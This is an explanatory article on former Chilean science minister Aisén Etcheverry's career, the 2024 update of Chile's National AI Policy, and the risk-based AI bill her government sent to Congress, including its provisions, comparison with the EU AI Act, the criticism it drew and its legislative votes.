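# Aisén Etcheverry, Chile's AI bill and the Santiago summit on AI ethics

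## Etcheverry's career and the 2024 update of Chile's National AI Policy

Aisén Etcheverry Escudero is a Chilean lawyer who served as Minister of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation under President Gabriel Boric from March 2023 to July 2025. As minister she updated the National AI Policy, the government's strategy for artificial intelligence, which directs ministries but does not bind companies. She also sent Congress a bill to regulate AI and hosted the regional summit that adopted the Santiago Declaration on AI ethics. Her ministry supported Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America. The policy is the oldest of these projects; it began under a previous government, and Etcheverry contributed to it before she became a minister.

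### A career in technology policy

Before 2023, Etcheverry worked mostly in Chilean state agencies that handle technology and research. According to *Aisén Etcheverry*, a profile by AS/COA, a New York forum on the Americas, she headed public policy at the industrial property institute INAPI, where she advised on international negotiations on intellectual property and data. She then ran the digital transformation committee of CORFO, the state development agency. From 2019 she led the country's research funding agency and became the first director of its successor, ANID. Her last job before the cabinet was in the presidency's ministry, where she coordinated work between ministries. CNN Chile reported that she joined a political party, Revolución Democrática, only in August 2023, five months into her term.

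Etcheverry was appointed science minister on 10 March 2023 and left the post on 23 July 2025, according to the official gazette (Diario Oficial, *Acepta renuncia de Ministra de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación*, 2025). Earlier in 2025 she had also stood in as government spokeswoman during Camila Vallejo's maternity leave. CNN Chile reported that she became head of strategic planning in the presidency after leaving the science ministry, which Aldo Valle, a former university rector, took over. Córdova, in *El plan de La Moneda*, described a plan to make her the leading figure in the president's team of advisers. That team ended with Boric's term in March 2026.

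### The 2021 policy and what it lacked

President Sebastián Piñera's government produced Chile's first AI policy. In 2019 officials compared other countries' strategies and found more than 30 AI initiatives already planned or running in Chilean public services. Piñera then asked the science ministry for a national policy and an action plan. The ministry convened twelve experts, later joined by two academics who had drafted a Senate report on the subject. Diario Oficial's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021) contains the policy and the government's account of its public consultation, which drew more than 8,000 participants through regional working groups, groups that citizens convened themselves, and online seminars. Most of these participants attended an online seminar, and 209 people commented in detail on the draft.

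The policy had a ten-year horizon and three parts, which Chilean officials call axes. The first covered what AI depends on, such as trained people, networks and data. The second covered research and adoption, and the third covered ethics, regulation and social effects. The policy's action plan contained 70 priority actions and 185 initiatives, with 26 billion pesos (about US$32 million) of public money. Semanario Local reported that Etcheverry attended the launch as head of ANID. Her agency had a role in the plan because one measure steered doctoral scholarships towards AI.

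Some of this had happened by 2023, when Chile had a National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) and a second research centre for the social study of AI. The weakness was in government itself. *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, the handover report of the science ministry (MinCiencia), lists what Boric's team found on arrival: principles that no one had turned into instructions for public bodies, a small and informal network of AI contacts across ministries, no baseline of what the state was able to do, and no legislation. Boric's government had an obvious reason to make what it inherited look bad, but UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, reached a similar view in 2023. It found that Chile had many AI programmes and no means of tracking whether they worked.

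After ChatGPT's release, and a month after taking office, Etcheverry reconvened the policy's experts and added some new ones. In a ministry release that Mediabanco published, she argued that AI had not caught Chile by surprise, because of the 2021 policy, but that new uses such as ChatGPT called for another look at what the state should do. She said that she had helped build that policy and that in under three years attention had moved from developing the technology to its consequences for society. The experts discussed automation and jobs, the blurring of true and false, and whether to regulate through general principles or specific laws. They agreed that even specialists found the technology hard to understand.

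Etcheverry was cautious about regulation at that point. She first wanted to know exactly what Chile would be regulating and to study the models of the European Union, the United States and China. She thought each model reflected that power's strategic position. The ministry's summary included a line she used that day, "El temor se aborda con conocimiento" (fear is dealt with through knowledge), which she credited to one of the experts in the room.

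### The UNESCO readiness assessment

The study she wanted came largely through UNESCO. In November 2021 the organisation's 193 member states had adopted the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It starts from human rights, human dignity and environmental sustainability, derives principles such as transparency, accountability and privacy from them, and lists policies that governments can adopt to apply those principles. It is also based on the view that light-touch regulation is not enough.

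UNESCO designed the Readiness Assessment Methodology, or RAM, to help governments apply the Recommendation. It examines a country's laws and institutions, rather than its AI systems, in five areas: legal and regulatory, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. Assessors first use a questionnaire to produce a diagnosis, then gather priorities through a public consultation, and finally write recommendations for a national strategy. In Chile, a consultancy named Foresight did the drafting, the ministry supplied information and helped to run the meetings, and a US charity, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, paid for the work. Because the ministry took part, the assessment was a joint exercise with the government rather than an outside audit.

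UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) describes the consultation, which took place in June and July 2023. Just over 200 people met in six regions, each group with its own theme, and more than 100 experts took part online. The organisers used a method called backcasting, in which participants imagined good and bad versions of Chile in 2050 and worked backwards to the actions needed now to reach the good versions and avoid the bad ones.

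| Region | Theme | Attendance in person | Among the worries raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antofagasta | Work | 33 | AI replacing people faster than they can change jobs |
| Valparaíso | Democracy | 37 | False content, surveillance, loss of autonomy |
| Santiago | Government | 38 | Automated decisions that citizens cannot understand or appeal |
| Biobío | Health, education and security | 32 | Not knowing whether one is dealing with a person or a machine |
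| Araucanía | Regulation | 28 | Rules that are obsolete soon after they pass |
| Magallanes | Environment | 35 | Energy use of large models, electronic waste |

In her foreword to the report, UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos calls Chile the very first country to complete the assessment, while the executive summary calls it "one of the first countries in the world" to implement it. The ministry's later claim that Chile was the first in Latin America is consistent with both statements.

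The legal gaps were the most serious. Chile's data protection law dated from 1999, no single authority enforced it, and Congress had approved only four of some sixty proposed amendments. No law governed how the state buys AI systems or required anyone to tell citizens and consumers when they were dealing with one, and people harmed by an AI system had no specific route to compensation. UNESCO also found large inequalities in who could take part in the technology. In 2022 high-speed fixed internet reached 69.5% of urban areas and 10.1% of rural ones, and far fewer women than men graduated in science and engineering. Chile had no policy on AI's environmental effects or on its use for indigenous languages. Experts consulted for the assessment also cited political obstacles, including ministries that struggled to agree on priorities and a four-year presidential cycle that cut long-term plans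 short.

UNESCO made twenty recommendations and gave ten of them high priority. It advised the government to speed up the pending bills on data protection and cybersecurity, write the Recommendation's principles into the National AI Policy, and try out regulatory sandboxes, in which companies may test new systems under supervision before the ordinary rules fully apply.

### The policy of May 2024

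Officials had planned to publish the update by the end of 2023, but Etcheverry presented it on 2 May 2024 at La Moneda, the presidential palace, alongside UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay. The decree approving the update, Diario Oficial's *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025), is dated 11 April 2024 but did not appear in the official gazette until 28 January 2025.

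The update kept the original end date of 2031 and the three axes: enabling factors, development and adoption, and governance and ethics. Nearly all the changes are in governance and ethics. A table in MinCiencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the ministry's own edition, marks fifteen objectives as new since 2021, with fourteen under governance and ethics and none under development and adoption. Five subjects got their own sections for the first time: international coordination, the environment and climate crisis, inclusion and non-discrimination, children and adolescents, and cultural heritage. The focus on governance and ethics fits what Etcheverry had told the experts a year earlier about how the problem had shifted.

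Several of UNESCO's findings lead directly to items in the policy. To address the lack of an environmental policy, it includes a section with objectives on renewable energy and on using AI against climate change. It also promises training for civil servants and ethical and transparency requirements for public purchasing. A data protection bill was already in its last stages in Congress when UNESCO called for urgency, and it became law in 2024. UNESCO also gave high priority to a specialised body to monitor how AI systems comply with the law, but the decree's objectives under "regulation and institutions" include no such body.

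The government also held an online consultation on the third axis between January and March 2024, and 640 people answered. Agreement with its proposals ranged from 78.3% to 91.7%, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026* (2024). Because respondents chose to take part, these figures are weak evidence of what Chileans in general thought.

At the launch, Etcheverry made a more economic case for the policy than the document itself does. She argued that Chile had sat and waited during earlier waves of change but had now chosen to be a protagonist. She said that 24% of microenterprises, 30% of small and medium firms and 35% of large ones were adopting AI, and tied these figures to productivity and the president's growth agenda. The policy, however, describes adoption as low in both the private and public sectors and far from what its goals require, and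 notes that reliable data are scarce. It also aims to bring Chilean AI research up to or above the average of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2020 Chile spent about 0.33% of its economic output on research of all kinds, compared with an OECD average of 2.74%.

The policy's commitments are in a separate action plan, which has 177 measures spread over 14 ministries. A hundred had a 2026 deadline and were supposed to be complete before Boric left office, with progress checked every six months. The education ministry was to bring AI into the curriculum from preschool onwards. The health ministry was responsible for ethical rules for publishing health datasets, the social development ministry for guidelines to protect children, and the science ministry for a register of AI infrastructure. The decree includes none of these measures and leaves the detail of the initiatives to an updated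 plan "in the future". The measures therefore rested on agreements between ministries, and a later government could drop them without changing the policy.

### Guidance for public bodies

More than 100 public services were using AI in some form by the time of the launch. The ministry had issued them Circular 711, with an accompanying guide. Under the circular's criteria for developing and using AI systems, officials should be able to explain what a system does, be open about its use, protect personal data and avoid discrimination.

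MinCiencia describes the circular as giving the Chilean state its first official, uniform guidelines on AI. That is fair if the emphasis is on "uniform". UNESCO had already recorded an August 2022 guide from the government's digital division on the ethical design of data projects, and December 2022 model terms from the purchasing agency ChileCompra for bids that involve algorithms. Both were narrower than the circular.

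Officials also needed a way to apply these kinds of criteria to actual systems. Adolfo Ibáñez University designed two tools for public bodies and their technology suppliers, with funding from ANID. The Ministerio de Hacienda reported that Etcheverry called them part of the policy's action plan at their presentation. The university's public innovation laboratory, GobLab, has worked with the ministry on checking systems for bias, documenting them and assessing their impact. None of this put duties on private companies. That required a law, and the government sent Congress its AI bill five days after the policy launch.

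### How much of the plan the government carried out

It is unclear how many actions ministries had finished by March 2026. The ministry's handover report, where a count would be expected, gives none in its chapter on AI policy, either out of the 177 actions or out of the hundred that were due. The chapter does report that the network of AI contacts grew to 18 ministries and services, with regular reporting, and that a council of ministers for AI first met in 2025 to align priorities across government. It also describes a programme to help municipalities use AI responsibly, which answered another of UNESCO's recommendations, and a website for tracking the action plan.

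This omission is strange for a plan with six-monthly checks, especially since MinCiencia's *Plan de Acción*, an earlier plan for the 2021 policy, had sorted its measures into proposed, confirmed, under way and finished. UNESCO had also suggested a compliance report for 2025. The ministry's advice to its successors presents the network of contacts as a permanent mechanism, but a few pages later recommends formalising it so that it can survive a change of government and rely less on informal arrangements. The ministry had listed informality among the faults of the network it inherited in 2022.

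Outside opinion does not fill this gap. Azoulay called Chile a world reference for ethical progress in AI at the launch of a policy that her own organisation had helped to shape. Claudia López, a computer scientist at Federico Santa María Technical University, praised the policy's attention to critical education, employment and digital violence, and thought it showed that the government had listened during the consultation. She too was commenting on the day the policy appeared, and she was also an associate researcher at CENIA, which worked with the ministry.

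The ministry's preferred evidence is the Latin American AI Index. In the 2024 edition, Chile was one of three "pioneers" among 19 countries, with Brazil and Uruguay, according to ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) Reconfirms Chile, Brazil and Uruguay* (2024). CENIA produces the index together with ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region, so Chile's ranking comes partly from a Chilean centre with ties to the ministry. Infrastructure, talent and scientific output all count towards the score, and Chile was strong in several of these before Etcheverry took office. A country can therefore lead the region regardless of how many of their hundred actions its ministries have finished.

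## What the 2024 AI bill proposed

The bill that Boric's government sent to the Chamber of Deputies on 7 May 2024 would have placed duties on companies as well as public bodies, with fines for breaking them. Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024) contains the bill's 31 articles and the president's explanatory message to Congress. In the message, the government reviewed the European, US and Chinese models that Etcheverry had wanted to study a year earlier, and chose the European one, which sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. It justified the choice by citing an international consensus on risk-based regulation. This seems inconsistent with its own review, in which the United States relied on voluntary commitments from companies and China had separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic content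 and generative AI.

### Who and what the bill covered

The bill's definition of an AI system follows the one the OECD updated in 2023. An AI system is machine-based and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Systems can vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after release. The government wanted a definition broad enough to still apply as the technology changes.

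Most of the duties fall on "operators". These include providers, who develop a system to market it or put it into service, and deployers, who use one for anything other than private purposes. Importers, distributors and the Chilean representatives of foreign providers are also operators. A public body can be a provider or a deployer, and a provider counts as one whether or not it charges for its system.

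The 2024 bill would have applied to foreign companies if someone used their system's output in Chile. A company with no Chilean address would have had duties if, for example, a Chilean bank used its software to assess borrowers. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*, from November 2026, describes a narrower scope, limited to Chilean and foreign operators domiciled in the country.

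The bill exempted systems for national defence, which the defence ministry was to list in a confidential resolution. It also exempted research and testing before release if they respected fundamental rights, but not trials in real conditions. Free and open-source components were exempt unless a provider marketed them or put them into service as part of a high-risk system. Researchers and open-source developers would still have been liable for any damage they caused.

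### The four levels of risk

Article 5 sorts uses of AI into four levels. The examples in the table come from the ministry's explanation of the bill, which Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024) reproduces. The fines are in UTM, a Chilean unit of account that rises with inflation.

| Level | Test | Main duties | Maximum fine | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
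| Unacceptable | Incompatible with fundamental rights | Ban | 20,000 UTM | Sexual deepfakes that exploit children |
| High | Significant risk to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumer rights | Seven sets of rules, plus monitoring after release | 10,000 UTM | Software that filters job applications |
| Limited | Non-significant risk of manipulation, deception or error when people interact with it | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine | 5,000 UTM | A public service's chatbot |
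| No evident risk | Everything else | General principles only | None | Film or song recommendations |

The general principles apply to every operator at every level. They include human oversight, privacy, non-discrimination and consumer protection, but breaching them is not on the list of punishable infractions.

Under the bill, Congress would set the banned uses in the law itself. Article 6 would ban systems that use imperceptible techniques to make people harm their own health, and systems that exploit a vulnerability such as age or poverty to change someone's behaviour in a harmful way. The second ban would also cover systems that damage people's honour, integrity or free sexual development, especially children's. Social scoring and systems that sort people biometrically using sensitive personal data would be illegal if they led to harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment. Companies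 would not be allowed to build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, and no one would be allowed to use AI to infer emotions in workplaces, schools, criminal justice or border control.

Article 6 also bans live biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a database. It makes a wide exception for police and prosecutors, who could use such systems to protect public security and to prevent, investigate or punish crimes, including ordinary offences. They would have to act within the law, but the article does not require a judge's approval in each case. In practice, the ban would have applied mainly to private companies and to public bodies with no role in security.

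High-risk systems are legal if they meet the rules in article 8. The operator must keep assessing risks for as long as the system exists, manage its training data properly and provide documentation that shows compliance. The system must record security events, work in a way that its users can reasonably understand, allow trained people to supervise it, and be accurate and secure. Deployers must monitor it after release. If a system breaks the rules, the operator must immediately switch it off, withdraw it or recall it.

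The duty for limited-risk systems is weaker than it appears in the table. Providers and deployers need only "endeavour" to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. A breach is a minor infraction under article 24, but it would have been hard to show that a company had not tried.

A separate article of the bill covers serious incidents, which include deaths, major disruption to critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. Anyone may report one to the data protection agency, which then informs the operator. The bill requires the operator to notify the people affected within 72 hours of learning about the incident, but does not require the operator to report it to the agency.

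### How companies would classify their systems

Etcheverry presented self-classification as the bill's main practical feature. She told Radio Nuevo Mundo that companies would classify their own systems against a list, with separate rules for each category, and would not need certification or analysis before bringing a technology to market. Digital Watch's *Chile introduces updated national AI policy and new AI legislation* describes this approach as combining self-regulation with risk-based regulation.

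No article requires companies to classify their systems or record their reasons, but self-classification is implied because the bill has no approval step. Article 7 gives only a general test for high risk, and article 30 leaves the lists of high-risk and limited-risk systems to a regulation that the science ministry would issue within 12 months of the law's publication. It is unclear whether the high-risk rules would apply to a system that met the general test but was not on the list. Article 30 ties those rules to listed systems, so the operator would have had a good argument that they did not apply.

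Etcheverry explained why levels of risk matter by contrasting an algorithm designed to influence emotions with one that recommends music. The music recommender presents no evident risk, so its provider only has to follow the general principles.

The other system could fall into any of several risk levels. It would be illegal if it used imperceptible techniques to push people into harming themselves, or exploited a teenager's age to the same end. An app that openly tried to cheer up its users might present only a limited risk, and its provider would have to tell them they were dealing with a machine. The separate ban on emotion systems covers inferring emotions, not influencing them, so it would not settle the system's classification. A music service could also move up a level if it began to manipulate vulnerable listeners. The developer of each system is the first to classify it, based on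 what it does to people.

Suppose a software company builds a program to rank job applicants and a retailer uses it. The software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The ministry gave hiring software as an example of high risk, but the bill's text does not mention it, so both companies would need to check the eventual list. If the program was on it, they would have to meet the rules in article 8. The article mostly sets requirements for the system and does not divide the work between provider and deployer, though the retailer would clearly be responsible for monitoring the program in use. If the program also inferred candidates' emotions from video interviews, it could fall under the workplace ban instead.

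If the software company wrongly decided that its tool presented only a limited risk, the tool could go on sale without any authority noticing the mistake. A rejected applicant could then complain to the data protection agency, or the agency could open a case itself. If the agency found that the tool was high-risk and did not meet the rules, it could fine the operator up to 10,000 UTM, and the operator would have to correct the failure by withdrawing or disabling the system. The applicant could also sue for damages, but the government's message describes this as liability for fault, so proving harm alone would not be enough to win.

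Misclassifying a tool would not be an infraction in itself. A company that did so but still met the high-risk rules would face no penalty. This would keep costs low for careful companies, but it would also leave the agency with no record of how companies had classified their products unless it asked them.

### The council and the enforcing agency

A new Technical Advisory Council on AI would propose the lists of high-risk and limited-risk systems and update them at least every two years. It would also advise the science minister on how operators should comply. Its decisions would not be binding, since the ministry would issue the regulation.

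Officials would have had a majority on the council, which the government described as a mixture of the state, universities, industry and civil society. Eight of its 15 members were to represent ministries and public agencies, alongside three academics, two people from the technology industry and two from civil society organisations. The science minister or a delegate would chair it, and the minister would choose all seven outside members for two-year terms. Members would be unpaid.

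The 2024 text creates no separate AI regulator. Article 19 gives enforcement to the data protection agency, because the government reasoned that every AI system runs on data. The agency did not exist yet, and its creation depended on the data protection bill that Congress passed later that year. The agency was the closest the bill came to the specialised monitoring body that UNESCO had recommended. CNN Chile gave a different account in 2026, reporting that the bill would create an institution to supervise compliance, impose fines and audit high-risk systems.

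The agency could demand information from any operator and summon its managers and staff to testify. Once charged, an operator would have 15 working days to respond, and the procedure could last no more than six months. The operator could challenge the decision in its local court of appeals and then in the Supreme Court. In Poder Judicial's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024), the Supreme Court found this procedure broadly consistent with the model it recommends for disputes with public bodies, but wanted the bill to specify what kind of appeal it would hear.

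### What the fines were worth

The 2024 bill set a maximum fine of 20,000 UTM, which applied only to banned systems. The ceilings were 10,000 UTM for high-risk systems and 5,000 UTM for limited-risk systems. Etcheverry's slides for a talk on 31 May 2024, *Proyecto de Ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), show the same three figures. CNN Chile reported the same 20,000 UTM maximum in 2026. That maximum was worth about 1.3 billion pesos in May 2024, when a UTM was worth about 65,000 pesos. At about 70,000 pesos per UTM, it is 1.4 billion pesos, or a little over US$1.5 million at 900 pesos to the dollar.

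When setting a fine, the agency would consider how long the infraction lasted, how many people it affected, the operator's size and annual sales, and whether the operator had cooperated and tried to limit the damage. Article 24 lists using banned systems, breaching the high-risk rules in article 8 and failing to be transparent as infractions. It does not list failing to monitor a system after release, withdraw one that doesn't comply or notify people affected by a serious incident, so these failures would carry no fine.

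The law was to take effect on the first working day of the year after publication, but the regulation with the lists could arrive months later. A transitional clause would delay the rules that depend on a regulation until that regulation exists, but it refers to the regulation "of article 25", which is the article on fines. The drafters presumably meant article 30.

### Sandboxes, small firms and copyright

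The bill allowed any public body to set up a regulatory sandbox within its own field. A company would agree a plan with the body and test its system for a limited time. The company would be exempt from fines if it followed the plan and the official guidance in good faith, but it would still have to pay for any harm to third parties. The public body could stop the test if the company failed to reduce a significant risk.

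Small firms would get training and, as far as budgets allowed, priority access to these sandboxes. They would have no seat of their own on the advisory council, which would ask for opinions from an existing consultative body for small business. More important for their costs, the ministry could set different standards for meeting the high-risk rules based on an operator's type and size, though the bans would apply to small firms in full.

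Article 31 would have changed copyright law to permit text and data mining, the large-scale analysis of works involved in training an AI model. Anyone could have copied, adapted or distributed a lawfully published work without payment or permission if the only purpose was to extract, compare, classify or otherwise statistically analyse data from large numbers of works. The exception covered companies as well as researchers and gave rights holders no way to opt out. Its main limit was that the analysis could not be a disguised way of exploiting the protected works. The bill did not define disguised exploitation, so courts would have had to decide whether it included, for example, training a model that could reproduce long passages of a novel.

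### Comparison with the EU AI Act

Universidad de los Andes' *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (2026) describes Chile's bill as inspired by the EU AI Act. Their four risk levels and many of their bans are very similar, but the two would work very differently.

Etcheverry exaggerates one of these differences when she contrasts self-classification with certification before sale. Under the EU law adopted in 2024, the developer of a hiring tool also assesses its own product, and outside certification is mainly required for some biometric systems and for products that already need safety checks. But the developer must complete that assessment before sale, sign a declaration that the system complies and register it in a public database. The law lists hiring as a high-risk use. A developer that thinks its system is an exception must document why, and authorities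 can fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules. The Chilean bill had none of these steps.

The EU also regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, separately from their uses. Their developers must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Chile's bill has no such duties. It defines "technology providers", which include suppliers of pre-trained models, but doesn't count them as operators. Their only task is to help the operator, where appropriate, to withdraw a high-risk system that breaks the rules. A company like OpenAI would still have had a provider's duties for any finished chatbot it offered in Chile, depending on the chatbot's level of risk.

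National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement in the EU, with the AI Office overseeing general-purpose models. For banned uses, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Chile's maximum was less than a twentieth of the fixed European amount and did not rise with turnover, so it would have mattered far more to a Chilean start-up than to a large foreign developer. The lighter Chilean design would at least have placed fewer demands on a new agency. In the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, Andrea Saffie warns that the EU's extensive obligations can strain regulators with limited resources.

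### Etcheverry's case for a law

Etcheverry argued for regulation partly on commercial grounds. She told Radio Nuevo Mundo that the bill's European, UNESCO and OECD elements would make it fit well with the rules of the countries Chile sells technology to and buys it from. Her slides also list compatibility between countries' rules as a challenge, along with the growth of local industry and investment in infrastructure. She had made a broader case at the October 2023 summit in Santiago, calling AI "a matter of concern for every country in the world" and urging governments to agree on how to use it well, according to La Región Hoy.

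She also thought that a small country could influence those rules. *Balancing innovation and ethics* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes her telling France 24 that Chile did not aspire to a seat at the table with the great powers because "it already has one". After leaving office she put more weight on regional cooperation. In a Toronto speech reported in *La nueva cruzada internacional de Aisén Etcheverry* (Córdova, 2026), she said that Boric's government had wanted the law to provide a framework for Chile's AI sector, and had worked with other Latin American countries towards similar rules and shared infrastructure.

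The risks Etcheverry named in May 2024 concerned what particular systems do to people. She spoke of algorithms that influence emotions, and the ministry's explanation added deepfakes of children, biometric surveillance and unfair hiring. The government's message to Congress also discusses discrimination and the misuse of personal data at length. In Toronto she called for a regional response to the concentration of technological power in large companies. *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, a 2025 set of slides presenting the government's bill, had already raised this concern, warning of dependence on a few companies and countries for cloud services, chips and foundation models. This problem is hard to address with the bill, which regulates uses and places almost no requirements on the companies that supply the models.

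By November 2026, Etcheverry was criticising a cooperation agreement that the science ministry, now under Ximena Lincolao, had signed with OpenAI. In Cooperativa's *Exministra Etcheverry cuestionó acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI* (2026), she objected that "states are above all sovereign" and that Chile had no technology strategy behind the deal. She also pointed to US lawsuits against OpenAI over cybersecurity and the protection of minors. CNN Chile's *Exministra Etcheverry cuestiona acuerdo de IA entre Lincolao y OpenAI* adds that she criticised the lack of transparency about the agreement's terms. Lincolao was by then preparing to replace the bill's text with one that has no risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026).

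Neither the bill nor Etcheverry's May 2024 explanation of it mentions catastrophic risk or the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. She may have raised the subject elsewhere, but it had no visible influence on the bill's design. The closest provisions are a principle that humans should be able to control and supervise AI systems, and a definition of serious incidents that includes deaths and damage to critical infrastructure. European regulators address loss of control through the EU law's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which have no counterpart in the Chilean bill.

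## Objections to the AI bill, its votes in Congress and the 2026 rewrite

The government's bill joined another already before the Chamber of Deputies. Eight deputies, including Communists, Socialists and Christian Democrats, had introduced a bill on AI and robotics in April 2023, according to Facultad de Medicina UC's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). Their bill would have created a National AI Commission within the science ministry to evaluate and authorise AI systems (Diario Constitucional, 2024). The ministry thought the deputies' bill focused on controlling harm and did nothing to encourage development. In its handover report, MinCiencia also recalls warnings that its detailed and rigid scheme would be too expensive for start-ups and small firms. Critics later made much the same complaint about the ministry's own bill.

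The Chamber's science committee considered the two bills together, using the government's text, which had no authorising commission, as the basis. It held 41 hearings, 24 on the deputies' bill and 17 after the government's arrived. In July 2024 the government renewed the bill's urgency at the lowest of three levels, which in theory gives a chamber 30 days to act, but the committee took until May 2025. It unanimously approved the bill in general, then went through the articles and three sets of government amendments.

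The finance committee considered only one provision, a transitional article to fund a new head of department in the science ministry. The post was the only cost in the government's financial report. Some members doubted that the estimate was complete, and others objected to creating the post. The committee recommended rejecting the article. According to the ministry, members were also confused about what some of the bill's tools would do, but had few objections to its substance.

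### The votes of August and October 2025

The Chamber approved the bill in general on 4 August 2025, by 63 votes to 47 with 6 abstentions. MinCiencia gives that date in a footnote but places the vote in May in its main text. The footnote is right, since the ministry's June 2025 slides, *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, list the committee's approval in May and the floor vote as still to come. The Sociable also dates the vote to 4 August. Etcheverry had left the ministry twelve days earlier, so her successor, Aldo Valle, was minister for both of the bill's floor votes.

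The bill then returned to the science committee, which considered more than 100 amendments, including four more sets from the government. The government's changes tightened definitions, did more to promote innovation and added transparency towards the public. The government also dropped the article on the new post, citing austerity and a wish to focus the debate on the bill's substance. The committee finished on 6 October.

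A week later, on 13 October, the Chamber passed the bill article by article and sent it to the Senate, according to Digital Policy Alert. Deputies had asked for separate votes on several provisions, and MinCiencia acknowledges that the bill "could not advance complete" as a result, but does not list which provisions were dropped. In *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025) count 18 permanent articles in the text that reached the Senate, compared with more than thirty in the original.

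The bill also lost its Technical Advisory Council before it reached the Senate. The council was still in the text on 30 September, when the law firm ECIJA's *AI bill moves forward in Chile* (2025) summarised it. The Chamber most likely removed the council in the floor vote, given that the ministry later advised its successors to set up the council and to build on the committee's version of the bill instead of the one the Chamber sent to the Senate.

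The council was to propose the lists of high-risk and limited-risk systems. Without it, the bill kept its four risk levels, bans and fines, but no longer had outside experts to help classify systems. The Chamber's text also narrowed the definition of high risk to a significant risk to fundamental rights, dropping the original mentions of health, safety, the environment and consumer rights. This change may have less effect than it seems, since Chile's constitution protects several of these interests as rights.

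### European rules in a small market

The most developed criticism of the bill comes from Amunátegui and Aránguiz, who teach law at Universidad Católica, and Jara, who teaches mathematics there. They collected objections from the hearings and added their own. Amunátegui had already criticised the bill in 2024, so they were not neutral reviewers.

Critics mainly complain that Chile borrowed a European model without Europe's resources. The EU had years of experience with data protection and cybersecurity law before it regulated AI, while Chile was only starting to build comparable institutions. Roberts, who reported on a 2024 consultation of experts, found terms in the bill that resembled those in EU law but had no equivalent in Chilean law. Álvarez and Mena recommended putting the new data protection law into practice first. In 2023 the Senate committee on science and the future, which now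 has the bill, concluded that Chile was not ready for a framework law on AI.

Amunátegui and colleagues compare a general AI law to a "framework law for electricity". They argue that a chatbot that answers customers raises questions of consumer law, while one that assists in surgery raises questions of medical liability. They would amend the laws for each sector and let existing regulators enforce them. The bill also regulates uses and would have treated the two chatbots differently, which weakens the example. But they have a good point about who should regulate. A health regulator is likely to understand a surgical tool better than a new data protection agency would, and adding a general law to sectoral ones could leave companies unsure which authority to follow.

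The ministry answered that common standards would help Chilean products meet the rules of other markets. In June 2025 Camila Aguayo, an adviser to Etcheverry, defended the bill before the Santiago Chamber of Commerce (CCS). According to CCS's *Minuta Comite de Apoyo legislativo JUNIO 2025* (2025), she argued that it would encourage innovation and give companies legal certainty.

### Costs for companies

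Business groups objected mainly to the bill's vagueness and cost. Amazon told the committee that the definitions of unacceptable and high risk were too broad and that the bill overlapped with existing laws. ALAI, an association of internet companies in Latin America, expected a heavy administrative burden and legal uncertainty, especially over risk categories and civil liability. Durán, another critic from 2024, noted that a single general-purpose model is hard to classify because it can have many uses. The Sociable reported that Sebastian Martinez, who runs the software company Nisum in Chile, said some firms saw regulation as an opportunity to grow and others saw it as a burden.

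Amunátegui and colleagues also argue that classifying risk in advance forces innovators through a bureaucracy before they can enter the market. This objection fits the EU's law better than Chile's bill. They record the ministry's reply that the bill required no prior authorisation and that high-risk systems would have to meet its standards after release. A careful company would still do much of the work before launch to avoid withdrawing a product later, so it would bear some costs early.

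The ministry also responded to the cost problem with sandboxes, training for small firms and a standing discussion group with industry. In the June 2025 slides, it presented sandboxes as a way for start-ups to keep improving a product without sanctions while they learned. These measures would help firms that joined a sandbox, but they would not make the categories clearer for other firms.

### Enforcement without money

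Durán also objected that the bill gave the data protection agency broad new powers without a clear increase in its budget. Experts in the 2024 consultation doubted that the agency could find the systems it was meant to supervise, and expected some companies to hide their use of AI because they could not afford to comply. Roberts recommended more audits and regular reports so that the agency would not have to wait for complaints.

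The ministry's changes did not solve this problem. The ministry removed the only post the bill paid for, which addressed one of the finance committee's objections but strengthened the critics' objection. In its handover report, the ministry sensibly recommended training the officials who would apply the law and coordinating the agencies involved before it took effect, but neither measure provides a budget.

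### Gaps in the protection of rights

Other critics thought the bill protected people too little. The Transparency Council, which oversees access to public information in Chile, found the bill's provisions on transparency and explanation inadequate. Amunátegui and colleagues were surprised that the bill did not ban tampering with the data used to train a model. They also thought it offered no redress to people harmed by an AI system.

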